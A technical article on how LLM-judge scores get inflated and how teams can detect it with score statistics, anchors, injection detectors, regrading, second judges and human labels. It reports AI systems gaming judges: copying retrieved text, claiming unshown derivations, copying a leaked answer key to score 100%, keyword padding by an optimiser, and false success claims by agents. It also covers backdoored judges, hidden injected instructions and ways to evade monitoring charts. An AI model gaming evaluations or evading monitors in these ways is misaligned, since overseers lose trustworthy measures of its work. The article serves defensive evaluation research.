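A model can learn to exploit a judge without training on its scores. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and write an answer based on them. Developers often evaluate such systems with a judge that has no reference answer and checks only whether the retrieved text supports the response. Nagori trained the systems on easily computed measures of word overlap that stand in for the judge's criteria. Copying the retrieved text scores well on those measures, and many of the trained systems copied heavily.

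One of the judges, RAGAS Faithfulness, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the heavy copiers' answers, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model on the same questions. Counting only answers that a system stated itself, the systems trained with the study's own method averaged 0.21 accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Across 12 retrained systems, those that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74.

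An average over the remaining scores could hide all of this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, 5% are missing before training and 35% after it, and the answers that do get a score average 0.95 both times. A chart of that average would be flat, and the rise in missing scores would be the only sign of a change. Depending on what the missing scores would have been, the average for all answers could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95 before training and from 0.62 to 0.97 after it.

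Some shortcuts do not reduce accuracy. For example, some systems repeated the question in a marked section of the response, which did not harm the answer. Copying was harmful when the copied text replaced the answer, but it did less damage when the system answered first, because the copied text then only made the response longer.

Penalties for one shortcut can encourage another. In Nagori's experiment, a penalty for bad formatting raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a cleaning step alone. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that rewards for faithfulness made Llama models copy more on every set of questions tested. A penalty for copying made them shorten their answers instead, to 56–89% of the original model's length. A team that monitors only copying could therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

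### Damage in one category of question

Training can also spread a judge's mistake to new questions without much effect on the overall figures. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, over 814 runs, to answer factual questions from memory or decline. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts declined 98% of new questions of that type.

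This loss didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the category was a small part of the test. Single mistakes spread much less. When a judge rewarded one wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. A consistent error about one kind of item is therefore more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors, and the team has to chart scores and refusals by category to see it.

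### A perfect score from a leaked answer key

Automatic prompt revision can exploit a judge in much the same way as training, even though the model's parameters never change. In one of Wahi's tests, an agent for analysing contracts passed all 47 cases by copying the expected answers from a folder where the software had stored earlier results. When Wahi removed the files and the agent's tools and reran the test, it passed 32 cases (68.1%). The same thing happened in six sets of tests. Every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

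The perfect score revealed the problem, because one case had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would have produced. It treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation.

In a different test, the optimiser found that the judge rewarded certain terms in an agent's explanations. It instructed the agent to begin every explanation with standard wording full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at identifying faulty clauses. Because the new pass rate was still well below 100%, the rise would have looked on a chart like an unusually successful update.

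These results come from one developer's systems, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. Each pass rate comes from a single run, but repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case. That variation is far too small to explain differences of 32 and 57 percentage points.

### The marks that each kind of manipulation leaves

The table lists these patterns, with M for those that someone has measured and I for those inferred from how the manipulation works. Several entries for inserted text are inferred because the experiments altered every paper, whereas a real batch would contain a few altered papers among many normal ones. In such a batch, the upper tail should grow while most of the distribution stays the same.

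How quickly scores appear to change depends partly on where a team measures them. Training against a judge raises its scores over hundreds of steps, but a team that monitors only its live product would see a single jump on the day it released the new model.

| Manipulation | Sudden or gradual | Part of the distribution that moves | Pile-up | Missing scores | Concentration by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
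| Text inserted into an output | Sudden for each item (M); depends on how fast the practice spreads for the total (I) | Altered items jump to high scores (M); the upper tail grows in a mixed batch (I) | At high scores, with susceptible judges (M) | None expected (I) | In the authors or users who insert it (I) |
| Rewriting without new content | Gradual, as more people learn what the judge rewards (I) | Altered items gain 0.45 to 1.21 points out of ten on average (M) | Slight, from items already near the top (I) | None expected (I) | In people who can test their work on a similar judge (I) |
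| Change to the judge's prompt or software | Sudden (I) | The whole distribution (M, in an accidental case) | At one value, such as a default score of 3 (M) | Possible, and software may replace them with a default (M) | None, since it affects all sources (I) |
| Change to reference answers | Sudden (I) | Only items with altered answers (I) | None expected (I) | None expected (I) | In the affected type of item (M, in an accidental case) |
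| Training on the judge's scores or similar measures | Gradual during training (M); sudden at release (I) | Most of the trained model's scores (I) | Near the maximum on training prompts (M) | 28% to 41% with heavy copying (M) | In the trained model (I), and sometimes in one category of question (M) |
| Access to the expected answers | Sudden (I) | All items with a leaked answer (M) | At the maximum, with a pass rate of 100% (M) | None expected (I) | In runs that can reach the stored answers (M) |

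## Can the score distribution alone tell an attack from harmless drift?

The score distribution alone generally can't tell an attack from harmless drift, because manipulated outputs, a new mix of users and a more lenient judge can all produce exactly the same scores. When they do, no statistical test on those scores can tell them apart. A team can narrow down the cause only with information beyond this distribution, such as whether the input mix is stable or whether anchors still get their usual scores. Even then, a small or gradual attack can be too weak to detect.

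### Why a test on scores alone can't work

The judge in the control-chart example normally gives 10% of items a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. One month the shares change to 10/20/30/20/20. Someone may have manipulated a quarter of the items that deserve a 3 so that they score 5. Users may be sending more tasks that the product handles perfectly and fewer that it handles moderately well. Or an update may have led the judge to give a 5 to a quarter of the items that used to get a 3. All three produce the same histogram, so the team can't use it to tell them apart, however many items it collects.

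Similar explanations exist for any change from a distribution P_0 to a distribution P_1. To explain the change by judge drift, let K(s′|s) be the chance that an item that used to score s now scores s′. The only requirement is

Σ_s P_0(s)·K(s′|s) = P_1(s′)

and a suitable K always exists. The crudest one ignores the item and draws every score at random from P_1. To explain the change by input shift, keep the judge the same and make the items that score s more or less common by a factor of P_1(s)/P_0(s). This works if the judge always gives the same item the same score and P_1 contains no score that was absent before.

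Now suppose a test reads n scores and reports either "attack" or "no attack". If an attack and a harmless change give those scores the same joint distribution, then

P(test reports "attack" | attack) = P(test reports "attack" | harmless change)

A test that correctly reports 80% of such attacks therefore also falsely reports an attack in 80% of the matching harmless cases. The order of the scores doesn't solve the problem, because a version update can shift scores as suddenly as an attack, and changes in users' habits can shift them as gradually as a slow attack.

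Human labels would show that quality had not risen with the scores, but the cause could still be harmless drift. New kinds of cases can make an unchanged judge less accurate, as *PromptOps* (2026) also points out.

### What a team has to assume

Some attacks leave a recognisable pattern if the team knows the clean distribution. Suppose someone manipulates a random 10% of the items in the example so that they all score 5. Each score below 5 then loses a tenth of its share, which gives 9/18/36/18/19. If the judge instead became more lenient and gave one in ten items an extra point, the result would be 9/19/38/22/12. The share of 4s falls in the attack and rises with the lenient judge, so a team could distinguish these two cases.

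But a new customer who sends a tenth of the traffic, all of it easy requests that score 5, would also produce 9/18/36/18/19. The team can rule this out only if it knows that the input mix is stable. The table lists the facts that would leave manipulation as the most likely explanation, and how each could mislead.

| What the team knows | What it makes unlikely | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
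| The baseline comes from a clean period | An attack that was already under way | Nobody checked the baseline items for manipulation |
| The anchors get their usual scores | General judge drift | The judge changed only on items unlike the anchors |
| The mix of tasks and users is stable | Input shift | Requests became easier within a category |
| Nobody has released a new version of the product | System drift | The product changed between releases |

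### How small an attack can a test detect?

Suppose a judge's scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of items get a 5. Someone manipulates a random 1% of items so that they score 5, and nothing else changes. The mean rises by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The number of items needed to detect a rise of Δ is

n = ((z_α + z_β)·σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so n is (2.487/0.03)², or about 6,900 items. The share of 5s is a better statistic here. It rises from 5% to 5.95%, and detecting that takes about 3,400 items.

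| Share of items manipulated | Rise in the mean | Items needed to detect it | New share of 5s | Items needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 690,000 | 5.10% | 330,000 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 6,900 | 5.95% | 3,400 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 275 | 9.75% | 165 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 70 | 14.5% | 50 |

Detecting an attack one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many items. The figures are for a single planned test with an exactly known baseline, and a monitor that checks continuously would need more items. The formula for the mean also ignores the extra spread that manipulated scores add. Including it would raise the 70 in the last row to about 85.

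The sample size needed to detect manipulation depends heavily on how rare the top score normally is. If only 0.1% of clean items got a 5, about 270 items would be enough to detect manipulation of 1% of items. But the judge in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* rated replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of one model's replies got a 7. Raising a random 1% of those replies to 7 would increase the share of 7s only from 97% to 97.03%, and detecting that would take about two million replies.

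Statisticians have worked out when any test can detect a few altered values among many. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* considers n normally distributed values, of which a share n^(−β) has risen by √(2r·ln n) standard deviations. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is

r = β − 1/2

As n grows, a good test almost always succeeds above the boundary, while every test becomes little better than guessing below it. With 10 manipulated items among 10,000, β is 3/4, so each manipulated item's score must have risen by at least 2.1 standard deviations for a test to detect the manipulation reliably.

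Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the boundary to other distributions. Detection depends on how much more common extreme values are after manipulation than before. On the five-point scale above, 10,000 clean items produce about 500 scores of 5, give or take 22, so ten extra 5s are undetectable even if each manipulated item's score rose by three standard deviations.

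The higher criticism test is easy to apply to judge scores. For each possible cut-off, it compares the share of items scoring at or above that cut-off with the baseline share, divides the difference by its standard error, and keeps the largest result. The team doesn't need to guess how many items someone has manipulated or by how much.

Collecting more items doesn't help if the clean average moves by itself. Suppose it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to sample size. Detecting a lasting rise of 0.03 would then take at least 17 days, even with unlimited items each day. A single version update can also shift the average more than the attack does. On a 1–5 scale, the update that Li tested in *Who Drifted* would have raised most average ratings by 0.09 to 0.29 points, as much as manipulating 3% to 10% of the items in this example.

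### What anchors miss

Anchors can reveal a version update like that one, but manipulated outputs don't affect them. Li's 10% limit on false anchor alarms therefore still holds during an attack on the outputs, so the anchors usually won't trigger an alarm.

Li's product monitor checks only for falling scores, so it normally gives the verdict "none" when an attack raises them. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a team added a test for rising scores.

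| What happened | Anchor scores | Live scores | Verdict when testing only for falls | Verdict when also testing for rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product improved | Unchanged | Higher | None | System |
| Someone manipulated the outputs | Unchanged | Higher | None | System |
| The judge became more lenient | Higher | Higher | Judge | Judge, if the anchor alarm is fast enough |
| Someone used a hidden trigger in the judge | Unchanged | Higher | None | System |

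A team that sees "system" next to rising scores will probably conclude that its product has improved.

The hidden trigger in the last row is called a backdoor. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) added altered examples to a judge's training data so that the judge learned to give a high score to any output with a certain feature, such as a rare word or a writing style. In the most effective version, they altered 10% of the examples and could choose which ones. The average score of outputs with the trigger rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. On outputs without it, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o mini rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, so a test on clean items would have found no damage.

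One backdoor with a style trigger was less well hidden, as agreement on clean outputs fell to 23.8%. The attack was also much weaker when the simulated attacker could only post text online and hope it ended up in the training data. One trigger then raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3, while the other two slightly lowered it. The tests used only 80 prompts, so the change from 42.5% to 45.0% amounts to about two prompts. A large anchor set might catch a poorly hidden backdoor, but only if the team recorded its baseline before the tampering, because a backdoor present from the start would cause no change in the anchor scores.

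The tests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed that good results on clean anchors are also weak evidence of a judge's accuracy during an attack. Accuracy in those tests varied between subject areas, so an attacker could concentrate on the subjects the judge handles worst.

No published study appears to have tested whether a monitor can use judge scores to separate attacks from harmless drift. Li's experiments come closest, but they contain no attacks. J-Detector, listed in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, addresses a different problem. It distinguishes LLM judgments from human ones with an accuracy of about 85% to 95%, using features of the judged outputs as well as the scores. A direct test would need attacks, version updates and input shifts of similar size in the same stream. Its results would depend on which harmless changes it included, since some are indistinguishable from the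 attack by construction.

### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker ignores the monitor. Researchers who study data streams call changes over time in the data a model receives "concept drift", and changes that someone causes on purpose "adversarial concept drift". Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three features of adversarial drift. Only the attacker's items change, the change depends on the model in use because the attacker has probed it first, and the change is meant to make that model fail.

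A histogram of scores doesn't include the items' features or human labels, and Sethi and Kantardzic's detector uses both, with labels for fewer than 6% of items on average. They describe a worst case in which attackers learn to mimic harmless items perfectly. No classifier can then tell attacks from harmless items with the existing features, and the defender has to collect new kinds of data.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) reviews many drift detectors and concludes that they can't tell real drift from adversarial drift, because they measure how much the data have changed without analysing the new items. It suggests that real drift usually becomes stronger over time, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. That is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can imitate the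 gradual increase.

An attacker can avoid an alarm by staying just inside its limits, which *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls a zero-alarm attack. In the control-chart example, the normal mean is 3 and the standard error is 0.1. An attacker who controlled the daily mean exactly could hold it just below 3.3 on the Shewhart chart, just below 3.1 on the EWMA chart, or at 3.05 on the CUSUM chart without ever raising an alarm. If each manipulated item goes from 3 to 5, these shifts require manipulating 15%, 5% and 2.5% of the items, respectively. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses zero-alarm attacks as a benchmark to measure how much damage each detector still permits. By that measure, the CUSUM chart is six times as strict as the Shewhart chart.

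Most attackers could not realistically control the scores this exactly, because they would need to know the day's honest scores before adding their own. A zero-alarm attack also stops the occasional false alarms, so a long period without alarms could be a sign of one. The comparison of stealthy attacks therefore describes a second kind, the "hidden attack", which keeps alarms at their normal rate.

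An attacker can also avoid detection by exploiting the choice of time windows. Many monitors compare the last seven days with the seven days before. An attack that recurs every Monday puts one attacked day in each window, so after the first two weeks the comparison shows no change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that comparing two adjacent sliding windows misses exactly those changes that repeat at intervals of the window's length.

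A fixed clean baseline is much harder to evade this way. The average over every window has to match the baseline, so an attacker who raises scores on Monday has to lower them on other days and gains nothing on average. Combining several window schemes also helps, because a change has to go undetected by all of them. In the researchers' experiments, a pair of sliding windows and one fixed baseline missed a periodic change, but a fixed baseline of a different length detected it in at least 90% of runs.

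### Moving the baseline and provoking false alarms

A baseline that keeps updating gives the attacker another opening. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that accepts any point within a distance r of the current average and then includes that point in the average. The best attack adds points right at the edge of the accepted range. After i such points, the average has moved by

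D = i/n

if the detector always gives the newest point a weight of 1/n, and by at most

D = ln(1 + i/n)

if it started with n points and keeps all of them. D is measured in multiples of r.

Suppose a team accepts daily means within 0.3 of a baseline in which each new day has a weight of 1/30. An attacker who keeps the daily mean at the upper limit raises the baseline by 0.01 a day, so it goes from 3 to 4 in 100 days without an alarm. If the baseline were instead a plain average of 30 initial days and every later day, it would rise by at most 0.44 in the same time. A fixed baseline wouldn't move, but it also wouldn't adapt to harmless drift.

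Attackers can also cause alarms on purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk describe fake drift that makes a system adapt to false data during a stable period, or slows its adaptation to a real change. Fake drift can also use up the budget for human labels. If a team resets its judge monitor's baseline after every alarm it can't explain, the monitor may adapt to false data, because the manipulated scores become the new baseline. Kloft and Laskov mention a cruder "red herring" attack, in which someone sends so much junk that the operator turns the detector off.

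### How much can a careful attacker gain?

These attacks are less powerful when the attacker controls only part of the data. If attackers supply a share ν of the points and the honest points stay the same, Kloft and Laskov show that the average displacement can never exceed

ν/(1 − ν)

again in multiples of r. The cap is about 0.05 for an attacker with 5% of the points and 0.25 for one with 20%. Only an attacker with at least half of the points can move the average by the full distance r. In experiments with real web traffic and known exploits, the attacks behaved as the theory predicted.

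What an attacker gains by going slowly is also limited. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an attacker who knows γ, the average time between a CUSUM chart's false alarms. If the shift has a fixed size, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. If the attacker instead chooses a shift proportional to 1/√γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ, so the chart takes about as long to detect the attack as to raise a false alarm. But such a small shift does little harm per day, so the total damage (the size of the shift times the delay) grows only with √γ.

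Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove similar results for separate observations, including those with a finite number of possible values, such as judge scores. When the attack is small, the two averages are

time to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/D_0

detection delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1)/D_1

where h is the alarm limit. D_0 and D_1 are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much evidence each item provides on average, before and during the attack.

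The table applies these formulas to the judge that normally gives a score of 5 to 5% of items. The chart raises a false alarm once every 100,000 items on average, and the team has tuned it perfectly for each attack.

| Share of items manipulated | Items before the alarm, on average | Manipulated items among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 12 |
| 1% | 3,900 | 39 |
| 0.24% | 23,000 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 47 |

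The attacker's best strategy gets about 56 manipulated items through before the alarm, nearly five times as many as the most aggressive attack in the table. Making false alarms four times rarer would double that maximum.

This is a good argument for monitoring, since an attack can't have both a large effect and a long one. But the cap is too optimistic for most teams. A real chart is tuned for one size of shift, so an attack of a different size can last longer than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the attack ends with the alarm, but a team that mistakes the higher scores for a better product will let it continue. The limit on the attacker's share doesn't apply when a company submits its own model for evaluation, because the company controls every output. A small gain can also be enough, since an author who hides instructions in a paper needs only one acceptance, which no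 chart of average scores would reveal.

### Does polishing count as manipulation?

Suppose an author rewrites a paper to make it easier to follow, without changing the results, and the judge's rating goes up. The higher rating is justified if the rubric rewards clarity, but inflated if the score is supposed to measure only whether the results are correct. Tong and colleagues note that people use LLM judges partly because the judges pick up on style, which simpler word-matching measures miss. A defence that paraphrases every output before scoring could therefore be unfair to honest writers.

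Researchers also disagree on whether intent or effect matters more. Korycki and Krawczyk use intent to separate attacks, which are meant to cause harm, from noise, which comes from chance or human error. Sethi and Kantardzic also consider effect, and count a change as adversarial drift only if it makes the deployed model less accurate. An author who polishes a paper purely to please an AI reviewer, but also makes it clearer to people, is trying to influence the judge without making its scores less accurate. Training a model against a judge can inflate the scores even when no one intends to deceive.

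Scores alone can't show intent, because a judge scores the text and not the author's reasons for writing it. A team that only wants to measure quality can often ignore intent, since inflated scores are equally misleading whether or not anyone planned them. Intent matters when the team decides how to respond. If a judge rewards long words, the team can fix the judge, but if a supplier has hidden instructions in its outputs, the team may want to end the contract. To justify that, it would need to find the instructions, because a rise in scores could have a harmless cause.

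## Which further checks reveal manipulated scores?

A team has to look at more than the scores to tell whether they are inflated or the product has improved. It can screen the outputs for text aimed at the judge, score the same outputs again under different conditions, or have people label a sample. The evidence on these checks is still thin. Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works for their survey of judge security and selected only 45.

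### Screening outputs for inserted text

A detector reads each output before the judge does, and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. The simplest detectors use perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th of n tokens. Some automated attacks produce near-gibberish, which has high perplexity, but a fluent instruction has low perplexity and passes the filter. A windowed filter checks a few sentences at a time, so that a long normal text doesn't lower the perplexity measured for a short odd passage. A model-based detector uses an LLM to check whether the text contains an attack.

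In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested all three with RobustJudge, their software for running attacks on judges and defences against those attacks. The judges evaluated machine translations.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40% |
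| LLM detector | 27.3% | 67% |

The perplexity filter halved the attacks' success rate, but it also blocked 57% of harmless inputs. Blocking 57% of all inputs at random would have cut the success rate to about 26%, so the filter did no better than random blocking. The LLM detector did better than random blocking, which at the detector's blocking rate would have left a success rate of about 40%. These figures are averages over six language pairs, and the share of harmless inputs accepted varied widely between pairs.

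Other defences change what the judge reads. Splitting words into unusual tokens cut the attacks' success to 16.8%, but it preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring, so using it would in effect mean switching to a different judge. Putting delimiters around the output or adding a warning to the prompt preserved more than 92% of normal scoring but stopped no additional attacks. None of the tests included attackers who knew which defence they faced.

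### How many flags are correct?

An LLM detector's performance depends heavily on its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, which screened 10,054 texts for indirect injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email). The last two columns of the table apply the results to 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are manipulated.

| Detector's prompt | Injections caught | False positives | Flags | Share of flags that are correct |
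|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 11.0% | 1.4% | 150 | 7% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 73 | 32% |
| Three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 393 | 12% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 1,964 | 5% |

With three examples in the prompt, the detector flags 46 of the 100 manipulated outputs. It also flags 3.5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or about 347, so only 46 of the 393 flags are correct. The security-analyst prompt catches twice as many manipulated outputs, but 95% of its flags are wrong. It flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so flags could surge without any attack if a product began to handle more email.

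Screening only the outputs with suspicious scores can make the flags more reliable. In the previous section's example, 5% of honest outputs and all 100 manipulated outputs score 5, which makes 595 of the 10,000 outputs. If the team screens only those 595 with the three-example prompt, it gets 46 correct flags and about 17 false ones, so 73% are correct. This assumes that the prompt flags honest outputs that score 5 no more often than other honest outputs.

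### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Published accuracy figures often come from texts that resemble the detector's training data. Fomin also trained classifiers on a model's internal activations. Their AUC was 0.996 on new texts from the training datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors, each with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code answers. It caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2% in AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents at work. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. In a set of customer-service records, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose text had been in its training data and 56% of the others.

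Horizon-Labs, the best detector overall, caught 82% of injections in AgentDojo and 100% in the customer-service records, though its developers had trained it on similar material. But if 1% of outputs were manipulated, only 45% of its flags would be correct at an 82% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

At their default settings, the detectors' false positive rates on harmless records ranged from 0% to over 90%. Liu recommends measuring a detector on the inputs it will screen. This is especially important for a judge because both Fomin and Liu tested material that AI agents read, which may differ from the outputs a judge scores. A team could run the detector on stored outputs the team trusts, then on copies with planted instructions.

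### Scoring again without the hidden text

The protocol in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) removes white text, zero-size text and zero-width characters before the judge reads a document. It also sends a file for manual inspection if the text in the file differs from what appears on the page, because a mismatch can be a sign of tampering.

The team can then compare each output's score before and after the removal. If an output wasn't manipulated, its score should change only as much as it normally does between reruns, so a large fall shows that the removed text had raised the score. The same comparison works for visible padding. In a single test of Alibaba's PAI-Judge service, Li, Xu and colleagues added irrelevant text to a flawed answer, and its overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 depending on how long the added text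 was.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested two defences against hidden instructions on 100 papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference. The judge, DeepSeek-Chat, rated the clean papers 7.06 on average, and hidden instructions raised the average to 10.00. In one defence, the judge looked for instructions and rated the paper in the same request. In the other, a separate request found the instructions and software removed them before the judge rated the remaining text.

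| Defence | Attacks detected | Average rating | Papers more than 1.5 above their clean rating | Papers more than 1.5 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and rate together | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Detect, remove, then rate | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

Rating in the same request left 42 papers with badly wrong ratings, some because the judge appears to have overcorrected. A chart of the mean would not show this failure, because the averages under both defences are close to 7.06.

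Attackers can evade detection by wording their instructions differently. When Zhou and colleagues had a model write instructions meant to evade the combined defence, detection fell from 99% to 24%, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their clean ratings. They didn't test the separate detector this way. Rating an image of each page would keep out invisible text however it is worded, but not instructions that a reader can see.

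### Regrading with stricter instructions

Many outputs with inflated scores contain claims about their own quality rather than instructions to the judge. A team can test for this by having the same judge score the outputs again, this time with instructions to ignore such claims.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) rescored suspect answers from two models they had trained on science questions, using Qwen3-32B's verdicts as the reward. One model had learned to state that its answers were correct and met the criteria. It received full marks on one question for announcing a derivation it never gave. Keyword matching flagged 75.2% of this model's answers. The judge then scored the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 out of 1.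 Unflagged answers kept their old scores, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. Checking the quotations against the answers accounted for only 0.018 of the overall fall.

The other model's average barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. This might seem to show that the stricter instructions spare honest answers, but the keywords had flagged only 1.7% of that model's answers, so the judge scored very few of them again. Those few lost about 0.3 on average. Stricter instructions can lower any answer's score, so a team should regrade some outputs it trusts as well:

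inflation ≈ (average fall on suspect outputs) − (average fall on trusted outputs)

The trusted outputs need to have had similar scores to begin with, or regression to the mean will distort the comparison.

New instructions also cover only the shortcuts someone has thought of. In another run, Wang and colleagues found a model that listed what a good answer should contain without supplying it. Regrading cut that model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. They searched for these answers by looking for at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This rule can also flag genuine step-by-step advice.

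Some judges can't spot a false claim even when told what to look for. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell AI agents' real successes from false claims of success in simulated customer service. None of the five judges exceeded an AUC of 0.65 with any prompt tested (0.5 is chance). The judges also failed on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents signal completion by writing to a database instead of sending a message. A checklist explaining that an agent can't complete a change by just looking up records raised GPT-4o's AUC only from 0.394 to 0.537.

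### Paraphrasing before scoring

If a high score depends on exact wording, rewriting the output should lower the score. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) shows that attackers can paraphrase too, raising AI reviewers' scores by rewording a paper's abstract without changing its meaning. This leaves no instruction for a detector to find. The study suggests paraphrasing submissions as a partial defence.

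But paraphrasing can also remove differences that the judge needs. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on software that detects machine-written text. Scoring five paraphrases of each document instead of the original lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases reflected the style of the model that wrote them. Judging quality is a different task, but a similar problem may arise if the paraphraser makes clumsy and polished answers equally smooth. A drop in score after paraphrasing is therefore useful evidence of manipulation only if it is larger than the drop on trusted outputs.

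### Asking a second judge

A judge from another model family can reveal tampering with the first judge, since a hidden trigger trained into one model is unlikely to work on another. It can also reveal score inflation from training, as in the experiments where the gap between two judges widened. But even if the two judges agree, the scores may still be wrong, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

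Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these shared errors on comparisons with trusted labels. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges built from five open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, which gives 3.5. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56, which gives 1.4. These three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

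Switching providers made little difference to how strongly errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of judging model.

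Hossain and colleagues found the least overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. But the smaller judges were right only 66% of the time. If two judges have error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

p·q + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

The table applies this to 1,000 comparisons on which the first judge makes 80 errors.

| Second judge | First judge's errors it disagrees with | Errors it repeats | Correct verdicts it disagrees with |
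|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, ρ = 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, ρ = 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

The strong judge repeats 60% of the errors, and the weaker judge repeats fewer. But half of the strong judge's disagreements point to a real error, compared with only one in eight of the weaker judge's.

Attacks can carry over from one judge to another. Zhou and colleagues found that hidden text tuned on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's ratings by 2.72 points, while text tuned on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. GPT-5 would therefore make a good check on DeepSeek-Chat, but not the other way around.

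A measure that doesn't use an LLM judge may avoid some of these shared errors if reference answers exist. RobustJudge subtracts the change in a conventional quality measure from the change in the judge's score. For code, that measure is CodeBLEU, which compares a program's text and structure with a reference. CodeBLEU fell in 44 of the 53 cases where human auditors found that an altered program had become worse.

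### Choosing outputs for people to label

Human labels can show whether quality rose with the scores, but a random sample of all outputs may include few manipulated ones. If 1% of outputs are manipulated, 100 random outputs contain one on average. In the example where 595 of 10,000 outputs score 5, a random 100 of those 595 contain about 17 manipulated outputs.

Such a sample over-represents the top scores, so the team has to weight the results. It divides the outputs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and calculates

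θ = Σ_j π_j·θ_j

where π_j is group j's share of all outputs and θ_j is the share of its sample that is manipulated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this formula to estimate accuracy from groups based on a model's confidence. It points out that the estimate is valid because of the random sampling within groups and the weights, so the groups themselves can be based on anything.

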